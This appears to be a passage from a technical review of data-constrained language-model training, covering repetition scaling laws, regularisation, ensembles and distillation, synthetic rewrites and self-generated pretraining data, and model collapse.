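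Doubling the compute made the model worse under the first two recommendations. It helped only under the penalty law's recommendation, which was to make the model about three times as large and cut the epochs from five to three. This is fairly direct evidence that a larger model can learn more from a fixed text after further repetition has stopped helping. But the models had just 0.2 to 1.3 fresh tokens per parameter, much less than developers normally use. The point at which repetition becomes harmful also depends on the training recipe, since a tenfold increase in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, reduced P by about 70%.

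Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflicting advice to an error in the older baseline. Muennighoff's team had taken their Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann's data, and these explained 71% of the variation in the team's own single-epoch runs, compared with 99% for constants fitted to those runs. With the better baseline, the older law applied almost no discount to surplus parameters and also recommended larger models and fewer epochs. The measurements behind the four-epoch rule do not depend on this baseline.

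### Does a larger corpus bear more repetition?

Under the compute-data law, a larger corpus has a lower ceiling, but a theoretical result points the other way. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and training has to find the weights. They asked how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one epoch to match k epochs on N examples. Qin and colleagues mistakenly describe N as model size when they cite the result.

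In the standard case, when k is much smaller than log n, the avoidable error is proportional to

log(kn)/(kn)

Only the product of epochs and examples appears here, so an extra epoch is as good as new data. When k is much larger than log n, the error is

σ²d/(2n)

where σ² is the variance of the random noise in the data and d is the number of weights. The number of epochs has dropped out. By this stage the model has learned all it can from the examples, and what remains is the accident of which noise they happened to contain. The useful number of epochs therefore grows in proportion to log n. That is slow growth: going from a billion examples to a trillion raises it by only a third.

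The analysis also covers noise-free data in which some features are common and many are rare, a distribution closer to that of language. A model that repeats this data learns every feature it has seen. The remaining error comes from features that never appeared, and repetition cannot reduce it. The useful number of epochs now grows as a power of n, which can be much faster.

To test the idea on language, Yan and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They recorded when the whole run up to that point was worth only 75% as much as training on the same amount of fresh text. This happened after roughly four epochs with the smallest dataset and just under six with the largest. The runs used a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), whereas developers usually lower it during training. In the theory's standard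 case, the logarithmic growth depends on the rate being constant, and a fixed limit replaces it when the rate falls.

The most direct measurements so far also favour larger datasets. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They also measured how the loss fell with fresh text at each model size, so they could read the value of a repeated token from the measured curve instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs for those trained on 300. Model size made little difference.

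Chai and Xiong attribute the opposite trend in the compute-data law to how its effectiveness function is inferred. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fitted loss becomes a large error in the equivalent token count. When they applied a fitted formula to their own runs, the upward trend disappeared. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the loss was higher than after a single epoch on the same text, which no η between 0 and 1 can represent. Their explanation may be incomplete, because the training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay and used more of it when they repeated the text more, while Chai and Xiong used none.

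The excess loss they measured from repeating text, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, was very close to the simple penalty term, growing almost in proportion to r · N/D. This resolves an apparent contradiction about how model size affects the best number of epochs. With the stock fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the stock grew in step with the model, the best number on ordinary web text stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

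The effect of repetition depends on the type of text and the order of training, as well as size. Code can usefully be repeated fewer times than prose, probably because it is more predictable. Going through one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next was far worse than making repeated passes through the full text.

### What the laws imply for large models

The laws give roughly similar results for models of the sizes researchers have tested. The next table shows how much fresh text four epochs are worth, as a multiple of the corpus, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter. A value of 4 would mean that repeated text is as good as fresh text, and a value of 1 would mean that the three extra epochs added nothing.

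| Law | 600 million parameters | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qin and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, one constant | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four constants | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

For a model with 70 billion parameters, predictions range from repeated text being almost as useful as new text to it doing serious harm. Even the two versions of the penalty law, which were fitted to the same runs, give different answers on whether four epochs would be better than one. If training datasets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, repetition would postpone a shortage by 18 months if it multiplied the effective stock of text by 3.7, and by about six months if it multiplied it by 1.6.

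The middle column can be checked against a measured result from the comparison with 8.7 billion parameters, where training for four epochs raised loss by 0.5%. For the same set-up, the compute-data law predicts an increase of about 2%, the four-constant penalty 1.8% and the simple penalty 0.6%. This is only a loose check, because the runs used different text and training recipes from those behind the newer laws, but it suggests that the more pessimistic extrapolations exaggerate the decline.

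A better test would train a 7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 140 billion tokens and compare it with the same model trained for one epoch on 560 billion. Each run would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2.5 times as much as the 8.7-billion-parameter runs. Several shorter runs on fresh text would show how many fresh tokens the repeated tokens had replaced. The researchers would need to tune weight decay separately for each number of epochs.

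Training the same model on corpora of different sizes would test the dispute about dataset size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the compute-data law predicts that the ceiling falls from 2.6 to 0.8 times the corpus as the corpus grows from 35 billion to 560 billion fresh tokens. The results of Yan and colleagues and of Chai and Xiong suggest instead that the larger corpus could usefully be repeated for more epochs. The predictions differ most at 70 billion parameters, but the same four-epoch comparison would take a hundred times as much compute at that size.

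## Training on a fixed stock of text with unlimited compute

Most of those experiments used training recipes designed for a single pass through the text. Kim and colleagues at Stanford University looked for the best recipe when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text, a stock small enough that they could use far more compute on it than they would under Hoffmann's rule.

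With the ordinary recipe, training for more epochs or adding parameters eventually raised the loss. Even with the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss this recipe could reach was 3.75.

### Stronger weight decay

Larger models became useful again once the team increased weight decay, the pull of every parameter towards zero. Each training step changes a parameter θ as follows:

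θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

Here g is the adjustment calculated from the current batch of text, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. Patterns that occur in many documents do this more reliably than the quirks of a single document, so weight decay discourages memorisation. Developers usually set λ to 0.1, which at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step. The best λ for the team's two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

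With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together for each size, the loss fell steadily up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size that Hoffmann's rule recommends for 200 million tokens. The results fit

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves the excess over 3.43, a much faster decline than in the Chinchilla law. But at 1.4 billion parameters the excess is already only about 0.04, so even an unlimited increase in size would bring little more.

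The team compared methods by this limiting value, the asymptote, instead of by their results at a particular compute budget. This suits a world where compute grows much faster than text, because the method with the lower asymptote eventually reaches a lower loss even if it starts out worse. Lovelace and colleagues observed such a reversal when they compared a weight decay of 1.0 with the usual 0.1. On repeated text, the higher weight decay gave a higher loss at small compute budgets, but it improved more with additional compute and ended up with a lower loss.

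However, nobody can measure an asymptote directly. The formula above has three constants fitted to four model sizes, which leaves only one extra data point for detecting a bad fit. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the estimated asymptote by at most 0.02, but this only tests for noise and doesn't show whether the curve has the right shape.

### Many models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions together. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order. Each model gives every possible next token a score, and the ensemble averages the scores before converting them into probabilities. The models make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. The team cites one theory that a single network tends to learn just one of several useful clues in the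 data, while independently trained networks happen to learn different ones.

Three 300-million-parameter models averaged in this way already beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the limits for each approach.

| What grows without limit | Training settings chosen for | Limiting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single model | a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | a single model | 3.34 |
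| Number of 300-million-parameter models | a large ensemble | 3.27 |
| Number and size of the models | a large ensemble | 3.17 |

The best settings for a large ensemble use more epochs and less weight decay than the best settings for a single model, so each member overfits slightly. The members are individually worse but more varied, and averaging their predictions removes much of the error from overfitting.

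To convert these losses into amounts of data, the team repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the ordinary recipe's best results. According to this curve, the ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. The ordinary recipe already trained for several epochs, so these savings are in addition to those from repeating the text. The savings were smaller for the models the team actually trained. The ordinary recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

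The fitted curves for all the recipes level off between 1.89 and 1.96 as the amount of text grows without limit. With 200 million tokens, the best ordinary model is therefore about 1.8 above this floor. Unlimited compute would reduce the gap by 0.58, slightly less than a third, and closing the rest would require more text.

### Returning to a single model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, can avoid this extra compute. In one experiment, an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generated text without any prompt, and a new model the size of one member was trained on this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the student's was 3.36, and that of the best model of the same size trained directly on the original text was 3.57, so the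 student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

It also beat 3.43, the estimated limit for directly trained models of any size. A network with 300 million parameters can evidently represent a much better predictor than direct training finds, so the smaller models were not limited by their parameter count.

Distillation even worked with a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher. A fresh student of the same size and design clearly outperformed the teacher and reached about the same loss as the limit for a single directly trained model. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the student also trained on the original text, and the teacher had not extracted everything that text contained. The team's explanation, again borrowed from theory, is that the student in effect combines what the teacher learned with what a newly initialised network learns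 on its own. Mixing in the original text was important, since other researchers had found that models can deteriorate when they train on model-written text.

Models with lower losses also scored better on multiple-choice tests of science and physical common sense. The best ensemble outperformed the best ordinary model by over 9% on average. The team ran these tests only after choosing its methods, so it could not have tuned the methods to them.

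### Four billion tokens against 73 billion

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text and compared the result with a model trained on the whole collection. The table gives the average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Tokens | Average accuracy |
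|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Original settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and several epochs | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Original settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

The ensemble did better with about one eighteenth of the text, but the comparison was tilted in its favour. Smaller batches alone raised accuracy by almost four points on the small dataset, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not have this advantage. On MATH, the hardest of the three tests, the two were nearly tied, at 23.5% and 23.4%. All of these models had also learned from Llama's much larger original dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would do with only 4 billion tokens. The conference version of the Stanford paper omits the experiment from its abstract and main text.

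### Learning from hidden words

Another approach changes what the model has to predict. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout the text. Hiding different tokens each time turns one sentence into many prediction tasks, which might make repeated training on the same text more useful.

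*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued for this method, and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) examined how its advantage depends on the amount of unique text. The second paper trained every model on 96 billion tokens, including repeats, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones during training. They did so later as the stock grew to 1.5 billion tokens, and with larger stocks they did not overtake them before training ended.

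Much of the diffusion models' advantage seems to come from comparing them with poorly regularised autoregressive models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do equally well or better with other forms of regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both types with 100 million fresh tokens. At 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the autoregressive model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. A diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, so the small gap under strong weight decay does not show that the autoregressive model is better.

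Xu and colleagues then added random hiding to autoregressive training. Their model predicts the next token twice, once from the original text x and once from a copy x̃ with some tokens hidden, and training reduces

L(x) + λL(x̃)

where λ now sets the weight of the second task. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. The team estimates that this is worth about 1.3 times as much fresh text. The largest gain on a practical test, ten points on a set of yes-or-no questions, is weak evidence, because the model without hidden tokens scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

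### An open competition

Q Labs, an AI research lab, runs an open competition to find out how much a model can learn from 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. In March 2026, the lab's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold saving in data is not directly comparable with Stanford's 5.17-fold saving, because the Stanford team compared against a baseline with the best size and number of epochs it could find.

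Much of the compute in an ordinary ensemble goes into starting every model from scratch. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead collected many models from each training run. They repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model away from its current solution, lowered it so that the model settled into a new one, and saved a copy. After an initial period, each new copy also learned from the previous one by distillation. They used held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy in the final ensemble.

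This method needed only about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256. With 256 epochs, it reached a loss of 3.003 and was about 12 times as data-efficient as the baseline, by the competition's measure. With 960 epochs, the loss was 2.987 and the multiple was 12.9. Nearly four times as much training therefore raised data efficiency by only about 8%, which suggests that this method too is approaching a limit.

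Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tested what happens when a developer follows the penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues with much more compute. On 100 million tokens, the loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and then rose. The law assumes fixed training settings, so Baron and colleagues measured the best settings for 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs. They found that weight decay should be proportional to

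U^−0.87 · N^0.40 · R^0.66

where U is the number of fresh tokens, N the number of parameters and R the number of epochs. A model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much weight decay, and ten times as many epochs call for about 4.6 times as much. With these settings and ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times more. More compute now kept helping, so the earlier rise in loss was a fault of the recipe, not a property of the text.

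### Larger pools and smaller batches

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used somewhat more text, up to 3 billion tokens, and varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences a model processes before adjusting its parameters. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to discourage memorisation. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion fresh tokens, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. With the smaller batch, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough, so the thirtyfold increase from the Stanford study is not always necessary.

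Two further changes lowered the loss to 2.946: dividing the documents into new sequences for every epoch, and using the same parameters for input and output tokens, with weight decay applied to them. Over the whole series of changes, the best number of epochs rose from 8 to 32 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 40 to 240 for a 153-million-parameter model. Chai and Xiong found much lower numbers for the same amount of text, but their runs had no weight decay, so the numbers probably reflect the training recipe as much as the text.

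Small batches make training take longer, and extra chips cannot easily fix this. Each adjustment to the model depends on the one before, so smaller batches mean more steps that have to happen in order. More chips can make each step faster, but only to a point. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion fresh tokens might need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss. A developer with a deadline therefore has to use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

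### What a fivefold saving is worth

Kim and colleagues predict that their data saving will persist with larger amounts of text. They estimated it to be at least fivefold at each of their four dataset sizes, but the largest was 1.6 billion tokens, and large training datasets had 10 to 15 trillion by 2024. The prediction relies on the fitted curves for the different recipes having almost the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and almost the same floor. If both were identical, the recipes would save data by the same factor at every dataset size.

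Small differences between the curves matter a lot when they are extrapolated this far. If the curves shared a floor and an exponent of 0.235, the advantage of 0.58 at 200 million tokens would shrink to about 0.04 at 15 trillion. The fitted floors differ by up to 0.07, which is more than that entire remaining advantage. The curves therefore cannot show how large the saving would be at 15 trillion tokens, or whether there would be one.

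The formula that Xu and colleagues fitted gives a very different picture of the long run. Like *Skaling*, it couples model size and data:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ determines how abruptly the main limit changes from size to data. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million fresh tokens, the formula predicted the results at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for a formula of the Chinchilla type. It also fitted the Stanford results better. For a model of unlimited size it becomes

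L = 0.306 + 2.249 · U^−0.125

with U in billions of tokens. At 100 million tokens this gives 3.31, only slightly below the 3.35 that the largest model reached without hidden tokens, so here too there was little left to gain from size. But at 15 trillion tokens it gives about 1.0, while the Stanford curves give about 2.0. Differences in how the two teams divided text into tokens could explain some of this gap but probably not all of it. A formula can evidently be accurate for nearby dataset sizes and still be unreliable for much larger ones.

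Suppose the savings do carry over. Under Hoffmann's rule, data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold each year, data must double each year. A method that makes each token as useful as s tokens then covers log₂ s years of that growth.

| Method | Data saving | Years of growth covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Five large models, Kim and colleagues | 3.75 | 1.9 |
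| Unlimited number and size of models, Kim and colleagues | 5.17 | 2.4 |
| 960 epochs, Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 | 3.7 |

Each of these delays the data limit only once. After 2.4 years of growth, a developer would need another fivefold improvement to continue for another 2.4 years.

The savings also depend on having far more compute than would normally be used to train on that much text. If each of the five large Stanford models trained for 16 epochs, as the team's tuning rule implies, together they used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 11,000 times the optimal amount for 200 million tokens under Hoffmann's rule. If compute started at the optimal amount and grew fourfold a year while the stock of text stayed fixed, it would take between six and seven years to reach that multiple.

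When compute is more limited, an ensemble can do worse than a single model trained for longer. Mandal and colleagues compared ways to use four epochs of training on 100 million tokens. Four models trained for one epoch each reached a loss of 3.687 when combined, while a single model trained for all four epochs reached 3.365. Combining several copies of that single model, saved near the end of its training, lowered the loss only to 3.326.

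## Training on text that models wrote

In the Stanford distillation experiment, a student model trained partly on text that other models had written. Developers can also use model-written text in several other ways to stretch a limited stock of data. This section calls the model that produces the text the "writer" and the model that trains on it the "learner".

A model can rewrite human documents, for example by turning a web page into a list of questions and answers. It can also generate new documents from a small corpus, such as mathematics problems that combine ideas from several pages. In the most extreme case, each model trains on text that the previous model wrote, then writes the training text for the next one.

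These practices differ in where new information can enter. In a rewrite, most facts come from the human document, but a model that has trained on other text can add some of what it learned there. It can add more when it generates a new document, because the corpus may supply only the topic. A new document can also state connections between existing documents that a model would miss by training on them separately. If each model learns only from its predecessor, the data processing inequality applies, and no new information enters unless someone adds human text or checks the output against something outside the model. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish pure generation from interaction with an environment, in which a model runs code or calls a tool and learns from the result.

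### Rewriting web pages

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human-written text came from unfiltered web pages. To produce the synthetic text, they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reword such pages in the style of Wikipedia, turn them into questions and answers, or write textbook chapters from keywords.

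Training only on rewrites was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. In a finer search, about 30% rewrites also worked best. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss, although a mixture with one third textbooks did better than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens.

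The speed-up probably overstates what rewriting adds to a good corpus, since a filter could have removed many of the poor pages without any rewriting. The comparison also leaves out the compute spent on writing. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included that cost and found smaller benefits when they started from a stronger corpus. Their law is

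L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law, and F is a version of the repetition penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, which applies once the learner starts to repeat human text. The new element is a floor that depends on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The constants λ and ρ are fitted. The first logarithm raises the loss when human text is scarce in the mixture, and the second raises it when rewrites are scarce. A mixture can therefore have a lower loss floor than either kind of text alone.

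If the rewriting model has N_w parameters, the total compute is 6ND + 4N_wRD, where the second term covers reading the source and writing the rewrite.

The team fitted this law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, using educational web pages and rewrites by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Under the fitted law, the best share of rewrites for general text rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, where it levels off. The share rises largely because generating rewrites takes less compute relative to training as learners grow. At a share of 32%, generating the rewrites takes almost twice as much compute as training a 200-million-parameter learner, but less than 2% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter one. The floor E(R) does not contain N, so the team assumed that rewrites improve it equally for learners of every size.

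### Larger learners

The team tested its forecast by training a model with 22 billion parameters at 10^22 FLOP, and the loss came within 1.1% of the prediction. Qin and colleagues had projected from their compute-data law that paraphrases would be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Here, replacing fresh text with paraphrases still lowered the average loss. That result is inconsistent with a law that values a paraphrased token at no more than a fresh one.

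The next table groups the 16 kinds of test text and averages the results within each group. Loss is measured in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text.

| Test text | Learner, human text only | Learner, 32% rewrites | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, encyclopaedias, news and papers (8 sources) | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| Social media and forums (5) | 1.535 | 1.427 | 1.405 |
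| Mixed collections (2) | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.764 |
| Programming languages (1) | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

On ordinary edited text, rewriting improved the result by less than 1%. Programming languages alone account for a third of the average gain. The educational web pages the learner trained on contained little code, while the writer, SmolLM2, had trained on large collections of it. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites for code and mathematics rose to 100%, and they suggest that the learner was acquiring these skills indirectly from the writer's training data. So the 22-billion-parameter run is good evidence that a large learner can benefit from rewrites, but much of the benefit seems to come from human text that only the writer had trained on.

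The learner still beat its writer on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of the writer's training compute, so a writer's ability does not strictly limit the learner's. But the learner trained only on human text beat the writer on six sources, so rewriting accounts for only four of the ten.

In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, larger models gained less from training on model-written text. With 50 billion training tokens, as model size increased, a mixture containing two thirds rewrites fell slightly behind a mixture containing one third, and adding textbooks helped less. These trends come from models of up to 3 billion parameters and from extrapolation to larger ones.

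### A writer that knows no more than the learner

Roberts and colleagues tested whether rewriting works without a better-informed writer. They gave learners of 550 million to 3 billion parameters a fixed stock of 5 billion tokens of human-written text. Each learner's writer was a model of the same size that had trained for one pass on the same stock. To teach the writer to follow instructions, the team trained it further on 1,000 documents rewritten by an outside model, GLM-5.2. These rewrites totaled only 7 million tokens, so they added little outside knowledge.

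With human text alone, the final loss rose once there was more compute than three epochs needed. For learners of every size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter learner, the best share of rewrites in the training text grew from 13% with enough compute for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24. At 71%, about a third of the compute goes into generating the rewrites and almost half into training on them.

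More compute can thus improve what a model learns from a fixed corpus, even when the model that writes the training text has no extra knowledge. The size of the advantage is less certain because the runs on human text overfitted so early. Min's smaller batches and tuned weight decay made many more epochs useful, and they might have improved these runs too. Human text alone was also slightly better on questions about science and general knowledge, up to six epochs' worth of compute.

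In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rephrased a small set of documents and was then trained further on its own rephrasings. This improved performance on QuALITY, a test with questions about long passages, by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the original passages. Performance kept improving even after hundreds of versions of each document, but each further gain of roughly the same size required doubling the number of rephrasings.

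The method worked much less well on anatomy exam questions. Training on rephrasings of *Gray's Anatomy* added at most 3.0%, while letting the model look up passages in the book added 12.6%. The book therefore contained useful information that the model did not learn from hundreds of rephrasings. The team suspects the method did better on QuALITY because its questions were written for the particular passages in that dataset, whereas the anatomy questions probably did not come from this textbook.

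### Larger writers

Today's learner can become tomorrow's writer. For such a loop to keep producing gains, a better writer has to produce better training text.

Kotha and colleagues had models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase documents, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter writer with the 8-billion one improved the learner's performance by 3.8%, but moving to the 70-billion one added only another 1.2%. Training the writer on the documents before it rephrased them made no clear difference. If a writer almost nine times larger adds so little, one that has improved by a few percentage points can hardly sustain a self-improvement loop.

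Kang and colleagues compared writers of the same three sizes in pre-training a 1-billion-parameter learner. The 8-billion-parameter writer consistently beat the 3-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter writer was no better for questions and answers and was consistently worse for Wikipedia-style rewrites. The team suggests that larger writers may produce less varied text or have stylistic habits that do not help the learner, but it did not establish the cause.

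Both experiments used simple instructions to rephrase documents. Rephrasing gives a large model little opportunity to use its greater knowledge, so larger models might have an advantage on more demanding writing tasks.

### New documents from a small corpus

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, by Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), used such a task. This team, which is not the one behind the compute-data law, collected about 520,000 mathematical web pages and had a model list the topics and concepts on each. They linked concepts that appeared on the same page, chose combinations by random walks through the resulting network, and had the model Mistral Large write problems about them. The 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math wrote the solutions, which nobody checked. Including problems based on single pages, the dataset had 7.4 million examples, totaling 4.5 billion tokens.

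Learners with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters then scored 37.4%, 60.0% and 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Meta's own instruction-trained models of these sizes scored 28.0%, 47.5% and 48.9%, so the learners' advantage grew with their size. The team did not vary the size of the model that wrote the training text.

To predict the effect of more data, they fitted the error rate with

L(D) = B/(D₀ + D^β) + E

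where D₀ represents what the learner already knew about the task. On this basis they reported that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, and that an 8-billion-parameter learner needs about 1 trillion tokens to approach its best result while a 3-billion-parameter learner needs 4 trillion. Only the first column of results in the table is a measurement.

| Learner | 4.5 billion tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
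|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

The supposed plateau lies at 67 times the size of the largest dataset. The curves also put the smaller model ahead of the larger one by 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe for two related models that learn from the same material. The larger model did do better with the same few billion tokens, but that is weak evidence of how much model-written text either model could eventually use.

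A smaller experiment gives more useful evidence about fixed corpora. The team generated up to 150 math problems from each of 2,000 web pages. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on rephrased versions of existing problems soon stopped helping, while problems that combined concepts in new ways kept helping up to the largest dataset, 300,000 problems. But each new problem came with a solution from a much larger model. The web pages provided the topics, and the smaller model may have gained mostly from the larger model's knowledge of mathematics.

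Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, removed that teacher. Their method finds pairs of related documents in the corpus and trains a model to write the second document of each pair from the first. The model then writes new documents based on those in the corpus, and a learner of the same size trains on both the corpus and the new documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the constraint as a ban on distillation, because the model that writes the documents must learn from the same corpus as the learner. The only outside help was a small model that measured how similar documents were.

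The idea is that two related documents share a subject that neither fully expresses. To write the second, the model must infer this subject from the first. For example, given a page about coffee shops in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines. Ordinary pre-training treats documents as separate and does not directly train the model to learn these connections.

In the smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens but had only 10 billion tokens of human text. The comparison model repeated the human text 20 times. The new method repeated it 12.5 times and added 75 billion tokens of generated text, which it used once. This raised average accuracy on six question sets from 47.7% to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion different human tokens reached 53.2%, so the generated text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much human text.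 In a larger experiment, with 50 billion human tokens and a trillion training tokens, it provided 48% of that benefit, but the gain was only 0.84 points.

The comparison counts training tokens but not the compute used to train the model that wrote the text and to generate the text. A developer could have spent that compute on a larger model. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same repeated human text gained 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from generated text, although generated text did better on two of the three perplexity measures. The researchers think the two approaches could be combined, but they did not test generated text with the larger model, so their results do not show whether generated text helps more when either the model that writes it or the model trained on it is larger.

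The experiments suggest that more human text improves the model that writes the documents. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the documents generated from 10 billion human tokens and 8.7% of those generated from 50 billion, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The share of generated documents that were irrelevant to their source fell from 25.6% to 7.8%. The second model was no larger than the first, but the larger experiment also used more training.

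### When each model learns from the last

Errors can build up if each model is trained only on the previous model's output. Suppose that heights in a population have a standard deviation of 10 cm and a model estimates the average from 100 people. Its typical error is 10/√100, or 1 cm. The model then generates 100 heights around its estimate, and a second model estimates the average from these alone. The second model inherits the first error and adds another of about the same size. Since the squares of independent errors add up, the typical error after t generations is √t cm, which is 3.2 cm after ten generations and 10 cm after a hundred.

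Rare features can disappear completely. If a word occurs in 1% of sentences, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that sets the word's probability by counting its occurrences in a sample without it will never use the word, and neither will any model that learns only from that model's output. After two generations, the chance that the word has disappeared is 53%.

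Shumailov and colleagues brought this problem, known as model collapse, to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before, and found that the models got worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data.

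Developers would normally keep all of it. In the height example, suppose each model trains on the 100 real heights and every batch generated so far. Batch t then makes up only 1/t of the data, so its sampling error moves the estimate by only 1/t as much. In square centimetres, the average squared error after t generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/t²

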